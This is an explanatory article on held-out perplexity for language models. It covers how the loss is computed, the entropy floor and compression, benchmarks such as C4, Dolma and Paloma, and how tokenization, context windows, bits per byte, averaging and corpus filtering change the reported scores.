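# Evaluating language models by perplexity on held-out web text

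## What is held-out perplexity, and which corpora is it measured on?

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Perplexity is the standard measure of how well those probabilities predict the actual text. Frederick Jelinek and colleagues introduced it in 1977 for speech recognition. To measure a modern model's perplexity, a researcher takes text that the model has not trained on, collects the probability the model gave to each successive piece, and combines them into one number. A lower number means better prediction.

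The evaluation text has to be new to the model, because large models memorize passages from their training data, and a good score on a memorized passage doesn't reflect general skill. Developers therefore set aside part of their corpus before training, called the held-out split, and use it only for evaluation. For most large models, this split consists largely of web text, most of which comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages.

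Held-out perplexity is popular largely because it is convenient. Any text can serve as the test, nobody has to write questions or grade answers, and the score improves predictably as developers use more computing power for training.

### From next-token prediction to one number

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A fixed procedure called the tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. The tokenizer of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has 100,278 distinct tokens and splits web text into tokens that average 4.79 characters, as Scheibner, Smith and Bialek report in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025).

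Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, produces a base model. The model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training then adjusts its weights to make the token that came next more probable. Evaluation computes the probabilities in the same way, but with the weights frozen. The model doesn't generate any text during the test. The evaluator feeds in the real text and records the probability of each token given all the tokens before it.

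For a text of T tokens, t₁ to t_T, the loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

perplexity = e^loss

The loss is also called "cross-entropy loss" or "log-perplexity". Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. One bit equals about 0.693 nats.

Take the five-token text "Rain fell on the roof", and suppose that a model gave its tokens the following probabilities. (The first token has nothing before it except a marker for the start of the document.)

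| Token | Probability | Negative log, in nats | Negative log, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/64 | 4.159 | 6 |
| fell | 1/8 | 2.079 | 3 |
| on | 1/4 | 1.386 | 2 |
| the | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1 |
| roof | 1/8 | 2.079 | 3 |
| Total | 1/32,768 | 10.397 | 15 |

The loss is 10.397 / 5 = 2.079 nats per token, and the perplexity is e^2.079 = 8. On average, the model did as well as if it had faced eight equally likely tokens at every step. A model that gave equal probability to every token in OLMo's vocabulary would score a perplexity of 100,278, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 1.

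Because the formula averages logarithms, a single token that the model considers very unlikely can raise the perplexity sharply. If the text had ended in a word that the model gave a probability of 1/8,192, the total would be 25 bits instead of 15, and the perplexity would be 32 instead of 8. If the model gave any token in the text a probability of zero, the perplexity would be infinite.

### The entropy floor

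No model can reach a perplexity of 1 on ordinary text, since writers have real choices to make. Let P be the true probability of each continuation in a corpus and Q the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

−Σ P ln Q = −Σ P ln P + Σ P ln (P/Q)

The first part is the entropy of the text, which does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they match exactly. The loss therefore cannot fall below the entropy, and only the excess is due to the model.

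The lowest achievable loss, or floor, differs between corpora, so a lower loss on one corpus than on another does not show that a model predicts the first one better. For example, a model that always gives heads and tails equal probability has a loss of 0.693 nats per flip and a perplexity of 2, both on flips of a fair coin and on flips of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. That loss is the floor for the fair coin, but the floor for the biased coin is only 0.325 nats, a perplexity of about 1.38, so more than half of the model's loss there was avoidable. Similarly, a loss of 2.5 on poetry and 2.0 on encyclopedia articles does not show that the model is better at predicting encyclopedia articles, because poetry may have a higher floor.

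When two models share a tokenizer and are evaluated on the same text, their losses have the same floor, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their divergences. Percentage changes in loss are still misleading, because the loss includes the floor. If a corpus had a floor of 2.0 nats, a fall in loss from 2.2 to 2.1 would be a reduction of under 5 percent, but it would remove half of the reducible loss.

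The entropy of a natural corpus is the lowest expected loss any model could achieve on fresh text from it. Nobody knows its exact value, but any model's expected loss gives an upper bound. Claude Shannon made an early estimate of roughly 1 bit per character by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, the figure would be 4.8. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, instead of human guessers. They measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token on 925 Reddit stories, a perplexity of about 13. At three to four characters per token, that is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's estimate. They also found lower entropy in children's stories than in general fiction, and higher entropy in poetry.

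A longer context lowers the bound further. Shannon thought his own data levelled off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner and colleagues tested this with four open models on C4, a large corpus of English web pages. The loss per character was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, and three of the four models had almost identical losses beyond the first 1,000. Poems had a clearly higher loss, which did seem to level off.

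At such distances, Scheibner and colleagues estimate that the remaining entropy of some corpora is below half a bit per character. This is compatible with the Reddit figure, which averages over every position in stories of 100 to 2,500 tokens, including early ones. But their C4 sample included only pages of at least 4,096 tokens, which are unusual on the web and may well be more repetitive than shorter pages. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether the differences between genres come from the texts or from the models' training data.

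### Prediction as compression

The bits in the five-token example measure the storage the text needs. A token with probability p needs at least −log₂ p bits to store, and Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a method called arithmetic coding comes within a couple of bits of the ideal total on a long file. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the share belonging to the actual first token, divides that share among the possible second tokens, and so on. After "Rain fell on the roof" the remaining interval is 1/32,768 wide, so naming a number inside it takes about 15 bits. A decoder with the same model can retrace the divisions and recover the text exactly. Training a model to a lower loss is therefore the same as training it to store text in fewer bits.

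A compressor can also be turned into a predictor if it preserves order, meaning that the compressed files sort in the same order as the originals. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves that such compressors are equivalent to next-token predictors, in that either can be built from the other with almost the same error (the gap is at most 2). The order condition is necessary if and only if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Whether they exist is an open question, though modern cryptography assumes they do. If they do, a good compressor that doesn't preserve order need not yield a good predictor.

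*tufazip* (He, 2026) compressed one billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105,388,353 bytes with a Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. That is 0.84 bits per byte, which ranked second on a compression leaderboard more than twenty years old. The network has 163 million parameters and continues training as it processes the file. The decoder repeats the same training, so the final weights don't need to be stored. The compressed size includes the decoder and 4.33 megabytes of starting weights.

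Held-out perplexity does not penalize a model for its size. The test text must therefore stay out of the training data, because otherwise a model could score well by memorizing it.

### The test sets

The oldest test set still in use is Penn Treebank, in practice a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989. Its validation and test parts together contain only about 192,000 tokens, according to *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that gathers many of these collections. The text is already split into words, and a single "unknown" symbol replaces uncommon words, which removes some of the hardest predictions.

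In 2013 Ciprian Chelba and colleagues published the One Billion Word benchmark, a corpus of news text large enough to solve the problem of size. But they shuffled its sentences, so a model couldn't use the preceding text to predict the next sentence. WikiText-103, released in 2016, restored long contexts by using whole Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured".

Each of these collections came with a training set, and researchers normally trained on it before testing. In 2019, OpenAI instead trained GPT-2 on a broad collection of web pages and measured its perplexity on the established test sets without training on any of these collections. GPT-2 beat the best earlier results on most of them, but not on One Billion Word, whose sentences are shuffled. Since then, a perplexity score may measure how well a model predicts either new text from the source it trained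 on or text from a different source.

Leo Gao and colleagues released the Pile in 2020 as both a training corpus and a test. Many of its 22 parts do not come from web crawls. Gao and colleagues proposed scoring models in bits per byte to compare models with different tokenizers.

Most held-out evaluation now uses parts of large pretraining corpora, and C4 and Dolma are two of the most common. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, dates from 2019. It contains about 365 million documents from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, selected by automatic filters meant to keep natural English. Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, is much larger, at about three trillion tokens, and combines text from Common Crawl, Wikipedia, books, academic papers, code repositories and Reddit. The institute built it for open research on training data and used it to train its OLMo models.

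To make a held-out split from such a corpus, curators usually shuffle the cleaned documents, assign a small random share to a validation set (for decisions during development) and a test set (for final results), and leave the rest for training. The held-out pages have therefore passed the same filters as the training pages and come from the same crawls, often from the same websites, so a score on them measures how well a model predicts text similar to its training data. Because the split assigns whole documents, a paragraph that appears on two pages can end up in both the training and held-out data.

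### Paloma

The average perplexity over C4 or Dolma combines results on recipes, court rulings and game forums. Magnusson and colleagues built Paloma to break such averages down by source and domain. A source is a collection as its curators made it, such as C4 or The Pile. A domain is text from one setting or community within a source, such as a website, an academic field or a subreddit (a forum on Reddit).

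The 2023 preprint has 585 domains in 18 sources. The published version, which Magnusson and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, has 546 domains in 16 sources, because it leaves out The Pile, with 22 domains, and a collection of English from around the world, with 17. Results from the two versions appear side by side in the literature, so the counts are worth checking. The published version breaks down as follows:

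| Purpose | Sources | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets and training corpora | C4, mC4-en, WikiText-103, Penn Treebank, RedPajama, Falcon RefinedWeb, Dolma | 18 |
| Fine-grained domains | Academic papers and Wikipedia by subject, the largest websites in C4, 100 subreddits, 100 programming languages | 515 |
| Differences between dialects | Tweets in African American and White-aligned English | 2 |
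| Fringe communities | Manosphere forums, Gab, 4chan | 11 |

Most benchmarks before Paloma sampled evenly over a whole corpus, which left small communities with hardly any text. Paloma draws a sample of similar size from each domain within a source, with a target of at least 100,000 tokens per domain and a million per source in each split.

The benchmark comes with six baseline models of one billion parameters, each trained on a different corpus: C4, mC4-en, Falcon RefinedWeb, The Pile, RedPajama or Dolma. The first three corpora contain only Common Crawl text; the others mix it with curated material. The models are otherwise alike, with the same tokenizer and training settings and about 150 billion training tokens each. Magnusson and colleagues also removed from every corpus the documents that overlapped with the test data, except for code, where the method fails because of short repeated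 lines. If one baseline predicts legal text better than another, the difference therefore comes from the training corpus.

The absolute scores deserve less weight because the team stopped training halfway through a 300-billion-token schedule, and models improve markedly toward the end of such a schedule. A one-billion-parameter model is also very small by 2026 standards.

### Who uses the measure now

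Developers track held-out loss throughout pretraining and have recently begun to publish it as a sign of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the figures OpenAI released with the proposal, which cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5. The held-out text is OpenAI's own code, not web text.

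A public contest in 2026 used text from FineWeb, another corpus filtered from Common Crawl. Participants competed to reach the lowest held-out loss with at most ten minutes of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Weights and training code together had to fit into 16 megabytes, so this contest, like the Wikipedia one, took model size into account. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports over 1,000 participants and more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks.

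In the best-known race, the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants use eight H100s to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb's validation set as fast as they can. Jordan (2024) set up the speedrun in *Modded-NanoGPT*. The target loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 26.6 and matches Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which took 45 minutes to train. Jordan also states the target as a joint probability of at least e^(−3.28 × 10,485,760) for the first 10,485,760 validation tokens. Loss varies randomly between training runs, so a new record needs enough runs to show at the 1 percent significance level that the average loss meets the target.

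By early 2025 the record was just under three minutes, and by March 2026 it was 1.43 minutes. Some of the tricks probably work only on small models, as Jordan concedes. But when contributors scaled an October 2024 version up to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the GPT-2 of that size on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The computing cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's reproduction.

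AI agents now compete too. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 frontier models on a variant of the race restricted to changes to the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7 percent of the gap between the baseline and the human record.

Contestants in the speedrun may change almost anything except the stream of training and validation tokens. In January 2025, one of them switched to a tokenizer with a vocabulary nearly half the size and finished in 2.77 minutes, faster than any official record at the time. Jordan listed the run as notable but outside the rules, because a loss of 3.28 per token is a different target once the tokens change.

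## How is the number computed, and which choices change it?

The formula for perplexity is short, but using it requires several decisions. The evaluator picks a sample of documents, tokenizes them, feeds them to the model in pieces that fit in its context window, adds up the log-probabilities, divides the sum by some measure of length, and averages the results. Some of these choices hardly matter, but others can change the perplexity almost thirtyfold for the same model on the same text.

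### Documents and sample size

In C4, each document is a web page, but the curators of other collections had to decide what counts as a document. Dolma treats each Reddit post as a separate document, whereas Paloma's 4chan sample joins all the posts in a thread. This choice affects perplexity because a model has little context at the start of a document, and the start makes up a larger share of a short document. Magnusson and colleagues found that perplexity on Paloma's fringe forums closely tracked document length. Perplexity was high on short Gab posts and low on long 4chan threads, probably more because of the amount of context than the kind of language.

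Running a model over a whole corpus takes a lot of compute, so evaluators score a sample. To find out how large the sample has to be, Magnusson and colleagues took Pythia 1.4B, an open model with saved checkpoints from throughout its training, and measured its perplexity on 20 random samples of C4 at each of several sizes. The variance between samples fell roughly in inverse proportion to sample size, and it also fell as the model trained. Average perplexity hardly changed with sample size, apart from a slight drift at the smallest sizes. The team used these results to choose Paloma's minimum sample sizes.

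Another experiment in the same paper shows how much perplexity varies between samples. On four samples of 4 million tokens each, the fully trained Pythia had an average perplexity of 16.14, with a standard deviation of 0.11. On samples of 40 million tokens, the standard deviation was 0.03. If the same trend holds for smaller samples, the standard deviation would be about 0.2 at the million tokens required for a source, and about 0.7, or some 4 percent of the score, at the 100,000 required for a domain. These estimates are rough because they are extrapolated from only four samples.

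The minimum sizes also assume that other domains vary as much as C4 does, and some surely vary more. Because the team sampled whole documents until it reached the target size, a domain of books may contain only a few dozen books. The sampling noise matters less when two models are scored on the same sample, since an unusually hard document tends to raise both scores.

### The tokenizer

The five-token example from earlier shows how the tokenizer alone can change the score. The model's total loss on "Rain fell on the roof" was 15 bits over five tokens, for a perplexity of 8. Suppose another tokenizer splits "Rain" into "Ra" and "in", and a second model gives these pieces probabilities of 1/32 and 1/2. Their product is 1/64, the same probability the first model gave the whole word. If the other four tokens' probabilities are unchanged, both models assign the sentence the same probability. But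 the second model's 15 bits are spread over six tokens, which gives 2.5 bits per token and a perplexity of 5.7.

Per-token perplexity is lower when the tokenizer splits text into shorter tokens. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes this as a bias against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences. Token length depends mainly on vocabulary size. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the usual way to build a vocabulary, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. More merges give a larger vocabulary with longer tokens, and each token covers more of the text and is harder to predict.

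*Apples to Apples?* (2026) compares 50 small models in ten languages, each trained on one language's part of a corpus of translations, with five vocabulary sizes from 8,192 to 81,920. When the models were ranked by perplexity, those with the smallest vocabularies ranked highest regardless of language. Such a ranking mostly reflects vocabulary size, which developers choose before training. The rank correlation between a model's perplexity and the number of tokens in its test text was −0.93.

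The simplest remedy is to give every model the same tokenizer. Magnusson and colleagues recommend this wherever possible and trained their baselines with the tokenizer of GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model. But a trained model can't change tokenizers without further work, so this doesn't help compare models that already exist. The 2026 dispute over OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves arose from the same problem.

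### How much context each token gets

A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. The limit is 2,048 for Paloma's baselines. An evaluator can feed in each document separately, after a beginning-of-text marker, or join random documents end to end until they fill the window. Developers often join documents when tracking loss during training because they have already prepared the training data that way.

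Magnusson and colleagues measured both formats on C4, using four checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B and samples of six sizes between 4 and 40 million tokens. For each size they averaged the perplexity over four random draws. The table gives the lowest and highest of the six averages.

| Training tokens seen by the checkpoint | Separate documents | Joined documents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6–42.7 | 77.5–95.1 |
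| 26 billion | 22.0 | 19.9–22.9 |
| 86 billion | 18.5–18.6 | 17.9–20.4 |
| 286 billion | 16.1–16.2 | 14.7–20.1 |

Scoring documents separately gave almost the same perplexity at every sample size. Joining them roughly doubled the perplexity of the earliest checkpoint. For later checkpoints, joining made perplexity unstable, with no clear increase or decrease. Larger samples did not stabilize it. For the final checkpoint, the standard deviation was 0.9 at 4 million tokens and 3.3 at 40 million.

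Part of this contrast may come from the design. The team used the same four random draws throughout for separate documents but made new draws for each entry with joined documents, so unlucky draws had more chances to appear. Even so, the spread within each entry comes from four draws in both formats, and it was far larger for joined documents. Magnusson and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They suspect that the larger spread comes from cutting documents off at the end of the window, because where a cut falls depends on the lengths of the document's random neighbours. Text from one document can also influence predictions about the next. The team prefers separate documents partly because people usually give a model one text at a time.

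The evaluator has to split documents that are longer than the model's context window. With disjoint windows of 2,048 tokens, a 4,096-token document is cut in half and each half is scored separately, so the model predicts token 2,049 without any context. With sliding windows, the second window might start at token 1,025 and overlap with the first. The evaluator then scores only the new tokens, each of which has at least 1,024 tokens of context. The model has to process the overlapping text again, so a long document takes about twice the computation when the step is half a window.

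Sliding windows should lower the loss, because more context generally helps. Suppose each of the first 200 tokens after a cut has an extra 0.5 nats of loss. With 2,000-token windows, disjoint scoring would then raise the average loss by 0.05 nats per token and the perplexity by about 5 percent. The choice makes no difference to a document that fits into one window, as most web pages do, so it should matter much more for books and academic papers than for C4. It can also distort a comparison between models, because disjoint windows make fewer cuts in the text for a model with a longer window. Some of that model's advantage disappears if both models get the same amount of context.

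### One tokenization out of many

After the model has assigned its probabilities, the evaluator adds up their logarithms. A vocabulary usually allows many ways to split the same text into tokens, but the evaluator scores only the one that the tokenizer produces, so the result understates the text's probability. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) give the example of a vocabulary with the tokens a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, which allows four tokenizations of the string "cab" (cab, ca+b, c+ab and c+a+b). The model gives each of them some probability, and the true probability of the string is the sum of all four, but standard practice counts only the first.

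*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains that a model typically puts a small probability on every non-standard string of tokens. As a result, the probabilities that evaluators read off can add up to less than 1 over all possible texts, which makes the reported loss a little too high.

Adding up the probabilities of every tokenization, called marginalizing, is impractical because the number of tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, which means no efficient method is known. Researchers instead estimate it. They draw random tokenizations from a simpler distribution, divide the model's probability for each by the probability of drawing it, and average the results.

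Chirkova and colleagues used 30 such draws per text to estimate how much the standard method overstates the loss of GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM. For GPT-2, the overstatement was 0.30 percent on news, 0.45 percent on Wikipedia, 1.56 percent on tweets and 1.99 percent on transcribed speeches. For BLOOM, it ranged from 0.10 percent on French to 1.32 percent on tweets. It was below 0.5 percent for about half of the 16 combinations of model and text. The gap comes mostly from long, rare words. For about 90 percent of the word-sized pieces of Wikipedia, the standard tokenization had more than 99.9 percent of the estimated probability, but it had much less for words such as "temnospondyls".

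An earlier estimate is smaller when converted to the same units. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, trained models on news and found that perplexity improved by up to 1.9 percent on abstracts of scientific papers and 0.9 percent on German web text. The change on news itself was negligible. The figures for GPT-2 and BLOOM are percentages of loss instead of perplexity. On the abstracts, perplexity per word fell from 179.2 to about 175.9, which is a reduction in loss of 0.019 nats out of 5.19, or less than 0.4 percent.

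Cao and Rimell argue that evaluators should use the estimated sum anyway, because it separates the quality of the model from that of the tokenizer. Few evaluators do, and the shortcut seems harmless for most comparisons. If the correction never exceeds 2 percent of the loss, it cannot reverse the order of two models whose losses on the same text differ by more than that. It could reverse the order of two models with closer losses on tweets or on a language with little training data.

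### Bits per byte

The next step is to divide the total by the length of the text. Dividing by tokens gives the ordinary loss per token and makes the result depend on the tokenizer. Dividing by words, as Cao and Rimell did, avoids this but requires a rule for what a word is. Most researchers now divide by bytes. In UTF-8, the standard encoding of web text, an unaccented English letter takes one byte and characters in many other scripts take two or three. The number of bytes belongs to the text, so it is the same for every model:

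bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

= (tokens / bytes) × (loss per token / ln 2)

The second form can convert a published loss if the publication also gives the number of tokens per byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) applies it to a validation set from OLMo 3's training. The set contains 18,523 documents from C4, Dolma, the Pile and other collections.

Suppose that two models with different tokenizers predict the same 1,000 bytes of English:

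| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Total loss, in nats | 500 | 480 |
| Loss per token, in nats | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Model A has lower perplexity, but Model B has lower bits per byte. Model B is the better predictor. Its total loss is 20 nats lower, so it assigned the actual text a probability about 485 million times higher. Its perplexity is higher only because perplexity averages the loss over tokens, and Model B splits the text into fewer of them.

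Jayatilleke and de Silva (2026) found such a reversal in *Dynamics of Meaning*, which tested several models on historical texts in Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka. Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 2.86, while SinLlama, a variant of Llama adapted to Sinhala, had 186.67. But SinLlama had fewer bits per byte, 0.92 compared with 1.04 for Llama. Together, the two measures imply an average token length of about 1.5 bytes for Llama and 8.2 for SinLlama. A Sinhala character takes three bytes, so Llama's tokenizer splits single characters. The first two bytes are almost the same for every character, so many of Llama's predictions are of bytes that are nearly certain.

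Bits-per-byte scores are not comparable between languages. Khmer script, for example, needs about three bytes per character, so the same total loss gives a lower score in Khmer than in English. *Apples to Apples?* reports a rank correlation of −0.94 across ten languages between bits per byte and the number of bytes each language needs for the same content. The paper proposes comparing total loss on translations of the same text instead. Held-out web pages rarely come with translations, so a multilingual web corpus is best scored one language at a time.

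### Does bits per byte remove the effect of the tokenizer?

Many papers call bits per byte "tokenizer-agnostic". Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, dispute this with a thought experiment about models that have learned nothing. Such a model gives equal probability to each of the V tokens in its vocabulary, so every token costs log₂ V bits, and the score is

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × log₂ V

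A larger vocabulary raises the second factor and lowers the first, and the two changes do not cancel. The score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 for English web text, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. The method of building the vocabulary also changes the score. SuperBPE is a variant of BPE that can also merge pieces across word boundaries. At a vocabulary of 200,000, an untrained model scored 0.88 bits per byte better with SuperBPE than with ordinary BPE.

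These leads arise because BPE builds its vocabulary from text, making common strings single tokens. Even a model that chooses tokens at random therefore produces more English than one that chooses bytes at random. Schaeffer and Koyejo confirm this with a tokenizer that learns nothing from text and cuts it into blocks of k bytes. Its vocabulary has 256^k tokens, so an untrained model needs 8k bits to encode each k-byte token, which is exactly 8 bits per byte for every k.

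They also prove that no measure can have all of the following properties:

- With the tokenizer fixed, only the true probabilities get the best expected score.
- Two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- Untrained models get the same score under every tokenizer.

The proof starts with two tokenizers whose untrained models give different probabilities to the same texts. The first untrained model generates the test text, so its probabilities are the true ones. A third system uses the first tokenizer but copies the predictions of the second untrained model. The first property implies that this copy scores worse than the first untrained model, and the second property implies that it scores the same as the second untrained model. The two untrained models therefore have different scores, which contradicts the third property.

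Bits per byte lacks the third property, and its rival, the "unigram-normalized loss", lacks the second. The unigram-normalized loss is a model's loss per token minus the loss of a simple model that uses only the frequency of each token. Chaofan Tao and colleagues defended it in 2024 by citing its correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that this correlation came almost entirely from mixing small and large models, since large ones do better on both measures. It fell to 0.057 after they removed the differences between model sizes. The best vocabulary size also depended on the measure. It was always the largest tested, 96,256 tokens, when measured by bits per character, and somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128 when measured by the unigram-normalized loss.

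The criticism is correct, but it undermines bits per byte less than the word "myth" suggests. The measure gives the number of bits that a tokenizer and a model together need for a text, and Schaeffer and Koyejo agree that it does this well. The largest differences they report are for untrained models, and training must remove much of them, since the Transformer that compressed Wikipedia needed 0.84 bits per byte in total, less than the 0.88 lead that SuperBPE gave an untrained model. Bits per byte is a sound way to compare how well complete systems predict a text, but researchers still need to hold the tokenizer fixed to tell whether an improvement came from the network or the tokenizer.

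### Averaging

The last step combines many documents into one figure. Most evaluators pool all tokens and apply the formula once, so long documents and large domains count for more. The alternative is to compute a perplexity for each domain and take the arithmetic mean, so that every domain counts equally.

Averaging the domains' perplexities and pooling their tokens can give very different results. If 21 of 22 equally sized domains have a perplexity of 12 and the other has a perplexity of 10,000, the arithmetic mean is (21 × 12 + 10,000) / 22, or about 466, which is far from the perplexity of any domain. Pooling the tokens averages the losses before taking the exponential, which here gives the geometric mean of the perplexities, about 16.

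The example resembles a real case from the Pile. Two of Paloma's baselines, trained on mC4-en and Falcon RefinedWeb, had perplexities above 10,000 on the Pile's chat logs from the Ubuntu software community. Magnusson and colleagues report that the two models' perplexities on the other domains were in the low tens. An arithmetic mean is useful for detecting such failures, but it is a poor summary of how well a model predicts the collection as a whole.

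Pooled scores depend on how much of each domain is in the sample, and Paloma's equal samples do not match the proportions of the original corpora. Magnusson and colleagues supply a formula for converting the result to any other mixture:

perplexity = exp(Σ share of domain d × loss on domain d)

If the domain with a perplexity of 10,000 made up only 1 percent of the tokens, the pooled perplexity would be 12.8 instead of 16.

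Even a single paper can use "perplexity" for several quantities. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tests how models cope with new web data month by month, and it defines perplexity in three ways that give numbers that are not comparable. For web pages, it pools all tokens. For Wikipedia, it counts only proper nouns, which are more likely to reflect factual knowledge. For answers from the Stack Exchange forums, it takes the exponential of the loss on each answer and then averages over answers. The formula for answers does not divide by length, so a ten-token answer with a loss of 1 nat per token would count as 22,026, although its perplexity per token is only 2.7.

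### What a report needs to state

Another team can reproduce a perplexity score only if the report gives:

- the version and split of the corpus, the rule for document boundaries, and how the evaluator drew the sample
- the numbers of documents, tokens and bytes
- the model checkpoint and the tokenizer, including whether special markers count towards the score
- the length of the context window, whether documents were separate or joined, and the step between windows
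- the total loss and its unit, so that readers can convert between perplexity and bits per byte
- the method of averaging and the weight of each domain
- the variation between samples, if the differences between models are small
- whether the developers removed the test text from the training data

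## How do filtering and cleaning of the corpus change the result?

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* by Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) reports that C4 retains 365 million of the about 1.1 billion English pages in the original crawl. Such filtering affects perplexity by changing both how predictable the test text is and what probabilities the model learns from the training text. An ordinary held-out score combines these effects because curators filter a corpus before they split it into training and test sets.

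### Filtered and raw text

An experiment can separate the effect of filtering the training text from the effect of filtering the test text by training one model on filtered text and another on raw text, then testing both models on both kinds of text.

| | Tested on filtered text | Tested on raw text |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on filtered text** | The usual held-out score: how well the model learned what the filters kept, but not whether they kept the right text | What the filters cost: how badly the model predicts the kinds of text they removed |
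| **Trained on raw text** | The baseline for judging whether filtered training data helps on the text the filters keep | How well the model learned the web as crawled, including menus and gibberish |

Only scores in the same column can be compared directly, because they share a test text and therefore a floor.

In theory, a model loses very little on filtered text by training on raw text. Suppose a filter keeps a share a of all pages. Let F(x) be the true probability of page x among the kept pages and R(x) its probability among the dropped ones. Its probability on the raw web is then

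a · F(x) + (1 − a) · R(x) ≥ a · F(x)

If a filter keeps a fraction a of web pages, a perfect model of the raw web has a total loss on each kept page at most −ln a higher than a perfect model of the filtered web. C4 kept about a third of the pages, so the difference is at most about 1.1 nats per page. C4's pages average 427 words and punctuation marks, which makes the difference less than 0.003 nats per word or punctuation mark. This calculation ignores C4's rules for deleting single lines. A perfect model of the filtered web, however, gives every dropped page a probability of zero, so its perplexity on raw text is infinite.

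Filtering gibberish out of the training corpus can help a language model by leaving more of its limited size and training time for other text. But filtering still risks harming predictions on the kinds of text it removes more than it improves predictions on the rest. An ordinary held-out split cannot reveal this harm because it contains none of the removed text.

### C4's rules

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, built C4 to train T5, a model for tasks such as translation, summarization and question answering. Most of the text they extracted from Common Crawl was not natural language. Their filtering rules were meant to remove menus, error messages, gibberish and text they considered unlikely to help with those tasks, such as source code, but several of the rules also remove other text.

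| Rule | Text it removes |
|---|---|
| Keep a line only if it ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | Menus, headings, captions, and most table rows, verse and code |
| Drop lines of fewer than three words | Button labels, one-word replies |
| Drop pages of fewer than five sentences | Short posts, bare product listings |
| Drop pages containing any word on a list of "bad" words | Pornography, but also some medical, legal and political pages |
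| Drop lines containing the word "Javascript" | Browser warnings, but also sentences from programming tutorials |
| Drop pages containing "lorem ipsum" | Unfinished pages with placeholder text |
| Drop pages containing a curly bracket | Pages with code in many languages, and many pages with LaTeX formulas |
| Keep only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage | Copied text |
| Keep a page only if a language detector gives English a probability of at least 0.99 | Other languages, mixed-language pages and some English that isn't prose |

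Two of C4's filtering rules remove nearly all code. One rule removes any page that contains a curly bracket, so a three-line example is enough to exclude a long tutorial on C. The other removes lines that don't end in sentence punctuation. Python needs few curly brackets, but its lines seldom end like sentences, so this rule strips out the code and leaves the explanation around it. A page in C4 may therefore describe a function that calculates the area of a circle without including the function itself.

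Filtering can raise or lower the average loss, depending on what it removes. Removing menus should raise it, because they repeat from page to page and are easy to predict, while removing random strings, which are hard to predict, should lower it. Deleting a heading removes context that helps predict the paragraph below. Every line break in C4 follows one of a few punctuation marks, which helps a model trained on C4 but not one trained on raw pages.

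C4's filters keep text that looks like sentences, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Google's patent search contributes more text to C4 than any other website. Dodge and colleagues found that more than a tenth of its patents in the corpus came from patent offices that require a language other than English. Google translates such patents by machine, and the text of some older ones comes from scans and contains many recognition errors.

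### What the blocklist removed

The list of "bad" words originally kept offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. To find out how filtering with the list changes a corpus, Dodge and colleagues made a version of C4 that left out only this filter.

| Version | Pages | Words and punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filters | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
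| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

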